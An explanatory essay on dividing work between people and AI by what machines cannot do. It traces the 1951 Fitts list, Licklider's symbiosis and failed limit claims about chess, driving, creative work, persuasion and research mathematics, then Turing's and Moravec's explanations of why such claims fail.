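# Planning around what AI cannot do when its limits keep moving

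## What does it mean to divide work by what machines cannot do?

Anyone who brings a machine into a workplace has to decide which tasks it will do and which tasks people will keep. Engineers call this function allocation. A common method is to list what the machine cannot do and give those tasks to people. Suppose an insurance office buys software to draft replies to claimants. The drafts read well, but during the trial the software twice offers to pay claims that an experienced clerk would have queried. The manager therefore has the software write the drafts and the clerks check them, saying that the software cannot judge.

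Her answer may accurately describe the trial. But she then relies on it to write "exercises judgment on claims" into the clerks' job descriptions, hire two more checkers, pay for their training and fix the arrangement for three years. The trial covered only one version of one program in one month, and the job descriptions are undated. To conclude from "this software cannot judge claims now" that "judging claims is a job for people", she must also assume that the software will get no better at it while the arrangement lasts. She has not stated that assumption and has no evidence for it.

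A machine limit is a task that the AI systems available on a given date cannot do to a stated standard. In the office, the date is the month of the trial, and the standard might be that the software approves no more bad claims than an experienced clerk does. "The software cannot judge" has neither a date nor a standard, so it is hard to say what later result would show that it was no longer true.

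### The Fitts list

The best-known inventory of this kind came out of air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, an American body that planned equipment for the airways, funded a study of the human side of its work by ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) proposed a long programme of research in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. To decide where that research should go, they had to ask which functions of a future control system people should perform and which to leave to machines. Their general answer was eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

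| People appear to surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines appear to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
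| Inductive reasoning | Complex operations that require doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the machine column and leaves everything in the human column to people. The list's nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), dates from 1970.

The ten psychologists claimed less for their list than their readers did. Both column headings refer to "present-day machines". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes their warning, from the same chapter, that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The first objective of their research programme was to measure the relative abilities of people and machines at the critical tasks, because designers had few rules to go by. The wording of the list also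 seems to have been provisional, since the sixth human ability is judgment in the list but memory in the summary at the front of the report.

The warning was justified. According to the 1951 report, nobody had yet built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, or drawing general rules from examples. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou cited machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, and pointed to programs that under some conditions beat people at chess, face recognition, lip-reading and answering basic knowledge questions. The right-hand column has held up better, because the machines' lead in speed and calculation has only grown.

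*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a poll on how far opinion had moved since 1951. De Winter and Hancock asked 249 master's students in engineering whether people or machines were now better at each of the eleven abilities on the list. They asked the same of 2,948 people in 103 countries through a crowdsourcing site. The respondents judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had credited to people. The summary of the results reports no such reversal for improvisation, inductive reasoning or judgment. De Winter and Hancock also noted that Fitts and his colleagues had already anticipated some of the apparent disagreements. The poll collected opinions and did not test any machines, and a respondent's vote on "judgment" presumably depended a good deal on which machine came to mind.

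### Why critics rejected the list and engineers kept it

De Winter and Dodou count Alphonse Chapanis, one of the report's ten authors, among those who argued that advances in machines had made the list's entries out of date. His paper appeared in 1965, only fourteen years after the report. De Winter and Dodou also cite him among critics who, between them, faulted the list for leaving out motivation, cost, safety, the organisation around the work and the pace of technical change.

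In 1963, Jordan accepted every fact in the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that once a designer describes a person in terms that suit a machine, an engineer can generally build a machine that fits the description better, so the design process ends up removing the person. Jordan wanted designers to look at how people and machines complement each other. Fitts had already seen the difficulty in 1962. He reasoned that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a mathematical model of it, and should therefore be able to build a device that performs the function as well or better. On this reasoning, a failure to build the device shows only that psychologists do not yet understand the function. In the same paper, Fitts called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

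Dekker and Woods (2002) object in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that such lists treat automation as substitution, as though a machine could replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that automation changes the work, and that people adapt their skills and routines to it. A clerk who used to write letters and now only reads them has a different job, so what the manager learned about clerks in the old job may no longer apply. Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with the question of how to make people and automation "get along together".

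Fitts and colleagues had seen part of this too. They urged great caution about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down, and they suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people. The insurance office has set up the arrangement they were wary of. (The chairman of the committee behind the report expected readers to dispute the point, and thought that research could settle it.)

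*The ironies of human factors* (2025) judges the whole tradition more harshly. It argues that comparing people with machines led Fitts and his successors to work on people, through training, design and automation, until they performed as reliably as the equipment. The 1951 foreword is hard to reconcile with that reading, because it endorses the principle that engineers should make machines for people and not force people to fit machines. The foreword may be right about the aim, and the 2025 paper about the result.

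Despite these objections, a 1997 review found that practitioners still used the list, or variants of it, more than any other method of allocation. De Winter and Dodou explain this by treating the list as a scientific theory, meant to account for the allocations that designers have already made. They grade it on six criteria from the philosophy of science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They judge that it does well because it is short, has no equations, covers both physical and mental work, and fits practice in aviation or robotics, where computers gather data and run the routine control while operators diagnose, plan and decide. Its rivals are more precise but narrower in scope; one of them needs a queueing model of the driver's mind to decide when a car should display its messages. De Winter and Dodou also say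 that the critics who prefer to talk of complementarity never tell a designer whether to automate a given function.

This is a good defence of the rule behind the list, but a much weaker one of its entries. De Winter and Dodou argue that designers automate a function when the machine does it better, and that could stay true even if every item in the left-hand column moved to the other one. The insurance manager has copied an entry rather than adopted the rule. De Winter and Dodou did argue that the entries still broadly held, because artificial intelligence had not achieved what was promised in the 1960s and operators of automated systems still supplied the pattern perception, induction and improvisation. But that too was a judgement about present-day machines, those of 2011.

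De Winter has since put more emphasis on machines' progress. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, complain that their discipline lags behind AI. As a demonstration, they gave a vision-language model (an AI system that takes in pictures as well as text) nine instrument dials from a 1949 study by Walter Grether, one of the ten people who wrote the 1951 report, and had it score each dial on eight statements. The scores correlated strongly with the error rates and reading times that Grether had measured in 176 people. Engineers used to consult psychologists for this sort of judgment. De Winter and Eisma leave open how deeply the model understands a dial, and it may have learned something about Grether's results in training, since they had been in print for 76 years. Others still treat the list as a hypothesis worth testing. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues had 26 people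 share a blending task with a robot under four divisions of position and force control, to see whether the old principle holds for physical work.

### Licklider's temporary partnership

Nine years after the list, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), but he expected it to end. He began with a small study of his own working day, which he admitted was a sample of one. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once took several hours to convert six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. He concluded that computers should do the searching, calculating, plotting and simulating, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, chose the criteria, judged the results and handled the very improbable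 situations that no programmer had provided for.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems whose designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do mainly what had proved infeasible to automate. The insurance office is a system of the second kind, where clerks do the checking because it was left over after the other work was automated.

Licklider also gave his proposal a time frame. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that in the distant future machines alone would do the leading intellectual work. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years for developing the partnership and fifteen for using it, though he added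 that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Licklider thought general statements about computers' capabilities were "hazardous" because those capabilities were growing almost daily, but he still made several. One of them conflicts with the Fitts list. Fitts and colleagues had credited machines with the ability to do many things at once. Licklider held that a computer performs only one or a few elementary operations at a time, whereas the human nervous system has many channels active in parallel. The two statements may concern different equipment, but a designer who consulted both in 1960 would have had trouble deciding whether to assign parallel work to people or machines.

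In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Karpathy (2023) reads Licklider's paper as an argument that augmentation may be a stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to deserve thought. He also remarks that the signs of rapid progress Licklider cited, such as a program called the "general problem solver", turned out to be false. A planner who had taken 1980 as a firm date would therefore have counted on an ability that did not arrive. This is the reverse of the insurance manager's mistake, and it can do as much harm.

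Licklider's main claim was that the partnership would think far better than a person alone. That is a claim about augmentation, which means a person doing better with AI help than without it, whether or not the pair beats the AI alone. Complementarity is stricter, because it requires the pair to do better than either the person or the AI alone. (Critics of the Fitts list used the word more loosely, for any design that treats the two as partners.) The difference hardly mattered in 1960, because no computer could do the work by itself, but it matters once a machine can do the work well. A chess player and a program competing as one team, known as a centaur, may easily beat the player alone and still lose to the program alone. In the insurance office, augmentation would mean that clerks do better with the drafts than they used to do without them. To test for complementarity, the manager would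 also have to compare the letters that clerks have checked with the ones the software would have sent unchecked.

### Not now, not within the plan, never

"The software cannot judge" can mean that the software fails at the task today, that no software will reach the required standard before the three-year arrangement ends, or that no machine ever will. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

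A test can settle whether a machine fails at a task today, provided that the tester uses a current system and says what would count as passing. The Fitts list is a set of claims that can be tested this way, although Fitts and his colleagues based it on what psychologists knew at the time and asked for measurements to follow.

Planners have to forecast whether a machine's failure will outlast their plan, and the answer depends as much on the plan's length as on the machine. The same trial result might justify next month's rota but be almost no help in planning a ten-year training scheme. Such forecasts can be right. The 1951 report predicted that people would probably have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come", and sixty years later de Winter and Dodou still judged this correct. Licklider admitted his ignorance by giving a range of "10 or 500" years, but that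 is far too wide to plan with.

Failed trials are not enough to show that no machine will ever do a task. That takes an argument about what machines are. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, suspected in 1950 that most such claims were generalisations from the machines people had seen. Fitts similarly remarked in 1962 that inability to build the machine reflects ignorance of psychology. Still, it is easy to mistake a past failure for a permanent limit. Replying to the objection that a human function can be replaced if it can be described, de Winter and Dodou say that the list recognises abilities that are "uniquely human and cannot be described mechanistically". As evidence, they quote a 1951 statement that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively, though their article also mentions that computers had since acquired this ability through machine learning.

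The manager's arrangement depends on a forecast that machines will remain unable to judge claims for the next three years. She does not need that to be true forever, but a result that holds only for the month of the trial is not enough. If she had dismissed the clerks because the supplier promised better judgment by spring, she would also have been relying on a forecast, with no more support than her current one.

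## Which abilities were said to belong to people alone, and what happened to them?

The insurance manager is counting on software to keep failing at judgment for three years. People have made similar bets about chess, driving, creative work, persuasion and mathematics, and in all five fields machines now do much of what somebody expected to remain human. This section covers these cases because the claims failed, wholly or partly, so they don't show how often such claims fail. They are better evidence of how machines overcome a limit and how much of the original claim remains true afterwards.

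### Chess

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ended a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book about logic, minds and music, with ten questions about AI and his own speculative answers. One question was whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter thought not. He wrote that a program might beat anyone at chess, but it would be a general intelligence rather than a chess program. It would be as temperamental as a person and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

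In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis connects this guess to the book's overall theme, that a reasoner must be able to step outside a system and think about it from a higher level. If the best chess requires that ability, a program that has it should be able to do much besides chess.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over six games in May 1997. It used what engineers call brute force, simulating millions of possible plays every second and picking the best outcome, according to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*. Writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, already considered the speculation disproved. Deep Blue could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". It had no concept of a strategy or a fork, and it could not have answered "What is checkmate?" or worked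 out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the earlier match by finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them, which takes the kind of stepping back that the book describes. The 1997 result removed that evidence. Davis had allowed for this, writing that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who cannot, even if some later program overcame human abstraction at the board. That may well be true, but it no longer implies that people will win at chess.

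Kasparov's method has since worked in Go as well. Frey and Osborne recall in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that a program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and that in 2023 an amateur, with a computer's help, convincingly beat a Go program by using tactics it had not been trained on.

In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter's later response to Deep Blue was "so what?", since the machine's play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. This is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants to understand minds, but a tournament organiser deciding whether players may bring phones needs to know only how good a phone's moves are.

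### Driving

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into routine ones, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and non-routine ones, which nobody understands well enough to put into code. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes their two examples of non-routine tasks: steering a car through city traffic and deciphering the handwriting on a cheque.

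A year later Levy and Murnane gave the best-known version of the driving example, in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes how they placed tasks on a spectrum, with arithmetic at one end and pattern recognition at the other. Granting a mortgage is close to arithmetic, because a credit score predicts repayment well enough to serve as a rule. The left turn was their model case of pattern recognition, because the driver has to make sense of many moving images at once. Commentators later reduced their book to the claim that driverless cars were impossible. Levy disliked that summary and maintained only that automation would reach tasks like driving more slowly than many people predicted.

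Google began fitting Toyota and Lexus cars with self-driving equipment in 2009, according to 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*, and announced the project in 2010, only six years after Levy and Murnane's book. The cars could accelerate, stop at traffic signals, make turns and merge onto freeways. Engineers had collected large amounts of data on human driving and used it to predict what a person would do in a given situation, without anyone having discovered the rules for turning left. They had also made the task easier. *The Future of Employment* describes detailed three-dimensional maps of the whole road network, carried on board, which reduced much of the car's perception to comparing the road with the map. After a snowfall, the software could compare the road with records from the last time it had snowed.

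Many people then made the opposite mistake and expected machines to take over driving too soon. Frey and Osborne concluded in 2013 that algorithms were potentially safer and more effective drivers than people, and they expected most transport and logistics workers to be in the first wave of automation. In lecture slides from around that time, Osborne noted that Nevada had licensed a Google car in 2012, and wrote that automating mass-market cars "just requires the right algorithm". Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial ride-hailing by 2021, but it did not. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and Tesla also missed its target.

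Part of the difficulty was that the task had changed. A person sitting ready to take over can compensate for a flaw in a self-driving car. Chris Urmson of Google's project wanted to remove the steering wheel, arguing that anyone who has one expects to use it and that removing it avoids confusion about who is in control. Fitts and his colleagues would have understood his reasoning, since they doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and step in when it failed. But a car with no driver has to meet a much higher standard than the one Google demonstrated in 2010.

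By 2023, Frey and Osborne noted, people often ridiculed the autonomous vehicle industry for its early promises. The vehicles were working mainly in harbours, mines and warehouses, although robotaxi trials were under way from San Francisco to Shenzhen. Frey and Osborne gave two reasons for the delay. First, streets produce too many rare events for the training data to cover; their example was a snowman in the middle of the road. Engineers can fill gaps with simulated scenes, but the car will not learn from the simulation about anything important they leave out. Second, people tolerate errors less readily on a road than on a screen, because nobody can reverse a fatal crash, while a student can delete an invented reference from an essay.

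Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that its rides were available in 14 American cities by the start of September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts its driverless rides in California that month at 1,528,823, or about 51,000 a day. At that volume, driverless cars routinely make left turns across traffic.

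People's remaining advantage in driving is mostly geographical. Someone who learned to drive in Denver can drive in a town they have never visited, while Waymo adds territory a piece at a time. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports an expansion in late October across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. The economics are also unsettled, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

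A taxi firm that read Levy and Murnane in 2004 and planned on needing drivers for the next ten years would have been right, even though the book's argument was about to fail. A firm that believed the announcements and stopped recruiting in 2013 would have run out of drivers long before it could replace them with self-driving cars, and in most places it still couldn't. A machine may be able to do a task in a demonstration well before a business can depend on it, and in this case the gap was at least a decade.

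### Creative work and the 47 per cent

*The Future of Employment* became famous for estimating that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. The estimate depends on a list of what computers could not do. Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, no longer thought non-routine work was safe in general. They argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task unless one of three "engineering bottlenecks" applied.

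Perception and manipulation were one bottleneck. Robots had trouble recognising objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones and recovering when they dropped something. Engineers could sometimes avoid these problems by changing the robots' surroundings. The warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, for example, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could work out where they were. But Frey and Osborne did not expect a full solution within a decade or two.

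"The Future of Employment" argued that creative intelligence was hard to automate because people could not state what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to encode it, and because their values differ between cultures and change over time. Programs could already produce novel work. AARON had been making line drawings since the 1970s, and a program called EMI composed music in the style of particular composers.

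Social intelligence covered negotiation, persuasion and care. Computers had difficulty recognising emotion in real time, and more difficulty responding sensibly to it. Even text-only chat programs kept failing to convince judges that they were human in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's test. Frey and Osborne blamed the large amount of common sense that people have but find hard to put into words.

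The economic model in *The Future of Employment* makes plain how much depends on this list. It gives a firm's output as

Q = (L_S + C)^(1 − β) × L_NS^β

where C is computer capital, L_S is labour in tasks that computers can take over, L_NS is labour in tasks behind a bottleneck, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the bottleneck tasks count. Because C is added to L_S, a unit of computing can replace a unit of that labour directly. L_NS multiplies the result, so cheaper computing makes the workers behind a bottleneck more productive. If persuasion moves from L_NS to L_S, the same fall in the price of computing that used to help a persuader now replaces one.

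To turn the bottlenecks into a number, Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. Together with other machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, giving a 1 only if they thought that computers could do every task in the job, and a 0 otherwise. They then chose nine O*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces, for perception and manipulation;
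- originality and knowledge of fine arts, for creative intelligence;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others, for social intelligence.

A statistical classifier learned how the ratings related to the labels in the 70 labelled jobs, then assigned every occupation a probability of automation. Occupations that scored above 0.7 accounted for 47 per cent of employment. Frey and Osborne said these jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but did not try to forecast how many would disappear.

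They checked the classifier by repeatedly training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the labels of the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the labels fitted the ratings consistently, but not that the labels were correct, because they tested the classifier against their own judgements from 2013. Six of the nine ratings measure creative or social skill, so an error about those two bottlenecks would affect the whole estimate. One passage already suggested that much of software engineers' work might soon be computerisable, but the estimates put software engineers at low risk, along with journalists, scientists, art directors and architects.

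Frey and Osborne returned to the bottlenecks in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and of image generators such as DALL-E 2. Ten years before, they had written that a computer would need a very rich store of knowledge, and some way of scoring its efforts, before it could make a subtle joke. Now it had both. One user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. When George remarks that even a monkey could learn it, Jerry replies that he is not a monkey but a comedian. (The script also has the audience laugh when Elaine orders a chicken salad.)

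They conceded much of their earlier claim about social intelligence. They now thought AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They still considered long-standing relationships safe from automation where people meet in person. They also conceded creative work that recombines existing ideas, but not work that requires conceptual leaps. They thought AI might write another Batman plot, probably a dull one, but not *The Seventh Seal*. They reasoned that AI does best when somebody can specify what to optimise for, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can do that for something entirely new. They cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which an AI's solutions had high potential financial value but were generally less novel than people's. Their view that unstructured physical work is hard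 to automate stayed roughly the same.

Their account of what generative AI could do in 2023 seems fair. The trouble is that the standard has risen. In 2013 the bottleneck protected "occupations requiring a high degree of creative intelligence", which covers a great many designers and writers. By 2023 the example was Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a urinal as a sculpture. Hardly anyone employed in creative work does what Duchamp did, so a limit at that level protects very few jobs. Frey and Osborne seem to have recognised this when they predicted that AI would help average writers and designers to undercut more skilled ones, much as satellite navigation let newcomers compete with taxi drivers who knew the streets. (Drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent when Uber entered a city.)

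They also described some new limits, writing that language models competed with average human talent but not with superstars, and that such models might already be close to the best they could do. Both claims were about the models of 2023, and both were soon tested.

### Persuasion

Persuasion was one of the nine ratings behind the 47 per cent figure, and people who persuade for a living had reason to think their skill was safe from AI. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and they were less persuasive than professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

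Three of the experiments dealt with opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond the control group's.

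Besides 132 ordinary online workers, the researchers recruited skilled human opponents for the AI systems: 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were leading commercial models instructed to persuade by providing information.

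The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. They beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the tournament's best by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

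The AI's lead over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With those limits, the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Across the various groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

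In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected that computers would not be able to persuade people until they could read emotions and respond to them. Their reasoning may have been sound even though their conclusion was wrong, because the AI in these experiments seems to have persuaded people mainly by making many claims. In that respect it looks more like Deep Blue than like a gifted diplomat. Hackenburg and colleagues say the data do not show why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that works on a particular person.

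The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although these ratings may partly reflect how convinced they felt in general.

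When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

The result holds for text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers who had agreed to talk at length. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than a real campaign would. The experiments did not compare an AI with a doctor whose patient has trusted her for years, or with a negotiator across a table, so Frey and Osborne's 2023 claim about in-person relationships remains untested. Their remark that language models compete with average talent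 and not with superstars was contradicted by a contest with world champions, at least in text.

### Research mathematics

In mathematics, the supposed limit rested mainly on a low test score, and less on argument than in the other cases. In 2024 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest problems in an early version of the FrontierMath benchmark and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

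When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to an OpenAI results table reproduced by the software company Vellum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98 per cent and says that the model "saturates" the test.

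These scores are not all for the same set of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven more, after finding errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole. Some of the earlier failures may have been right answers that Epoch AI had marked wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The new set has 43 problems, of which two are public and do not normally count, so 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 out of 41. The rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent is too large for the corrections to explain all of it, but scores from before and after them are not directly comparable.

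OpenAI also paid for the benchmark. It had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If this had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those problems and 55 per cent of the withheld ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the table Vellum reproduces, Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scores 87.8 per cent on the corrected set. Both results are evidence against leaked answers being the main explanation, though neither tests Astra directly.

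Tier 4 also tests only part of what research mathematicians do. Somebody else has chosen each problem and knows the answer. The model submits a short piece of code that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and the marking ignores whether the reasoning would hold up as a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that is harder in this respect, based on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 1,217 problems in the catalogue, 652 remain unsolved and so have no answer key that could leak.

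OpenAI has claimed new mathematics by AI. In October 2026, it released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public, including a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and judge whether the result is new or interesting. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so specialists still have to check those before they can be counted as theorems.

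Each of these results, even the cautious ones, counts against Frey and Osborne's suggestion that language models were near their upper bound in 2023. Frey and Osborne did make an exception for major breakthroughs. But almost any large advance can be called a breakthrough after it happens, so the exception makes their forecast hard to refute and also much less useful for planning.

### The five cases side by side

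| Ability | Claim and reason | What machines have done | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: a program that beats anyone will be a general intelligence | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching millions of plays a second | Good chess reveals little about human thought or general ability |
| Driving | Levy and Murnane, 2004: a left turn across traffic needs pattern recognition, for which nobody can write rules | Google's cars handled traffic by 2010; Waymo served the public in 14 cities by September 2026 | Service only inside set areas |
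| Creative work | Frey and Osborne, 2013: nobody can state creative values clearly enough to encode them | Language and image models produced usable text and pictures by 2022–23 | Radically new ideas, on the 2023 evidence |
| Persuasion | Frey and Osborne, 2013: it needs social intelligence | AI beat elite debaters and canvassers in text conversations in 2025–26 | Face-to-face and long-standing relationships, untested |
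| Research mathematics | Tao, 2024: the hardest benchmark problems should resist AI for several years | Best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026 | Many open problems; OpenAI's unformalised results still need checking |

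## Why have arguments about what machines cannot do failed so often?

The people who made the five claims in that table knew their subjects, and most of them gave reasons. Such claims were already familiar in 1950, when Turing collected a number of them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and called them "arguments from various disabilities". In each, someone accepts that machines can do everything demonstrated so far but claims that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

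Turing noticed that people seldom offered any support for these statements. He suspected that they were generalising, mostly without realising it, from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one job each and were useless for a slightly different one. The reasoning would go like this:

- Every machine I have seen lacks X.
- The machines I have seen are a fair sample of all the machines that anyone could build.
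- So no machine will ever have X.

The faulty premise is that the machines people have seen are a representative sample of all possible machines. Turing compared it to the belief of most English children that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought the sample was misleading because most existing machines could store very little. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. He thought the complaint that machines lacked variety in their behaviour was only a way of saying that they lacked storage.

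This reply does not show that any machine will have X, and Turing did not claim it did. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed that she had no evidence that the machine could originate anything, but he did not accept this as evidence of a limit.

Later arguments are mostly better than the ones Turing collected, because they explain why machines should be unable to do X. These explanations have tended to contain the same few mistakes.

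### Judging difficulty by how a task feels

How hard a task is for people does not show how hard it is for a machine. People find chess and algebra hard and walking across a room easy, and many early AI researchers assumed that machines would too. Once they had programs that could play draughts and prove theorems, they expected vision and common sense to follow soon. The same assumption can also lead people to conclude that a machine will never do a mathematician's work because it cannot tell a cup from a chair, which any small child can do.

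In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had about a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because people are still bad at it. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

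Many people have since turned the paradox into a rule for predicting AI, that whatever is hard for people will be easy for machines and vice versa. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested this rule. A test would need a sample of all tasks, including many that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering certain ancient scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the paradox appear to hold.

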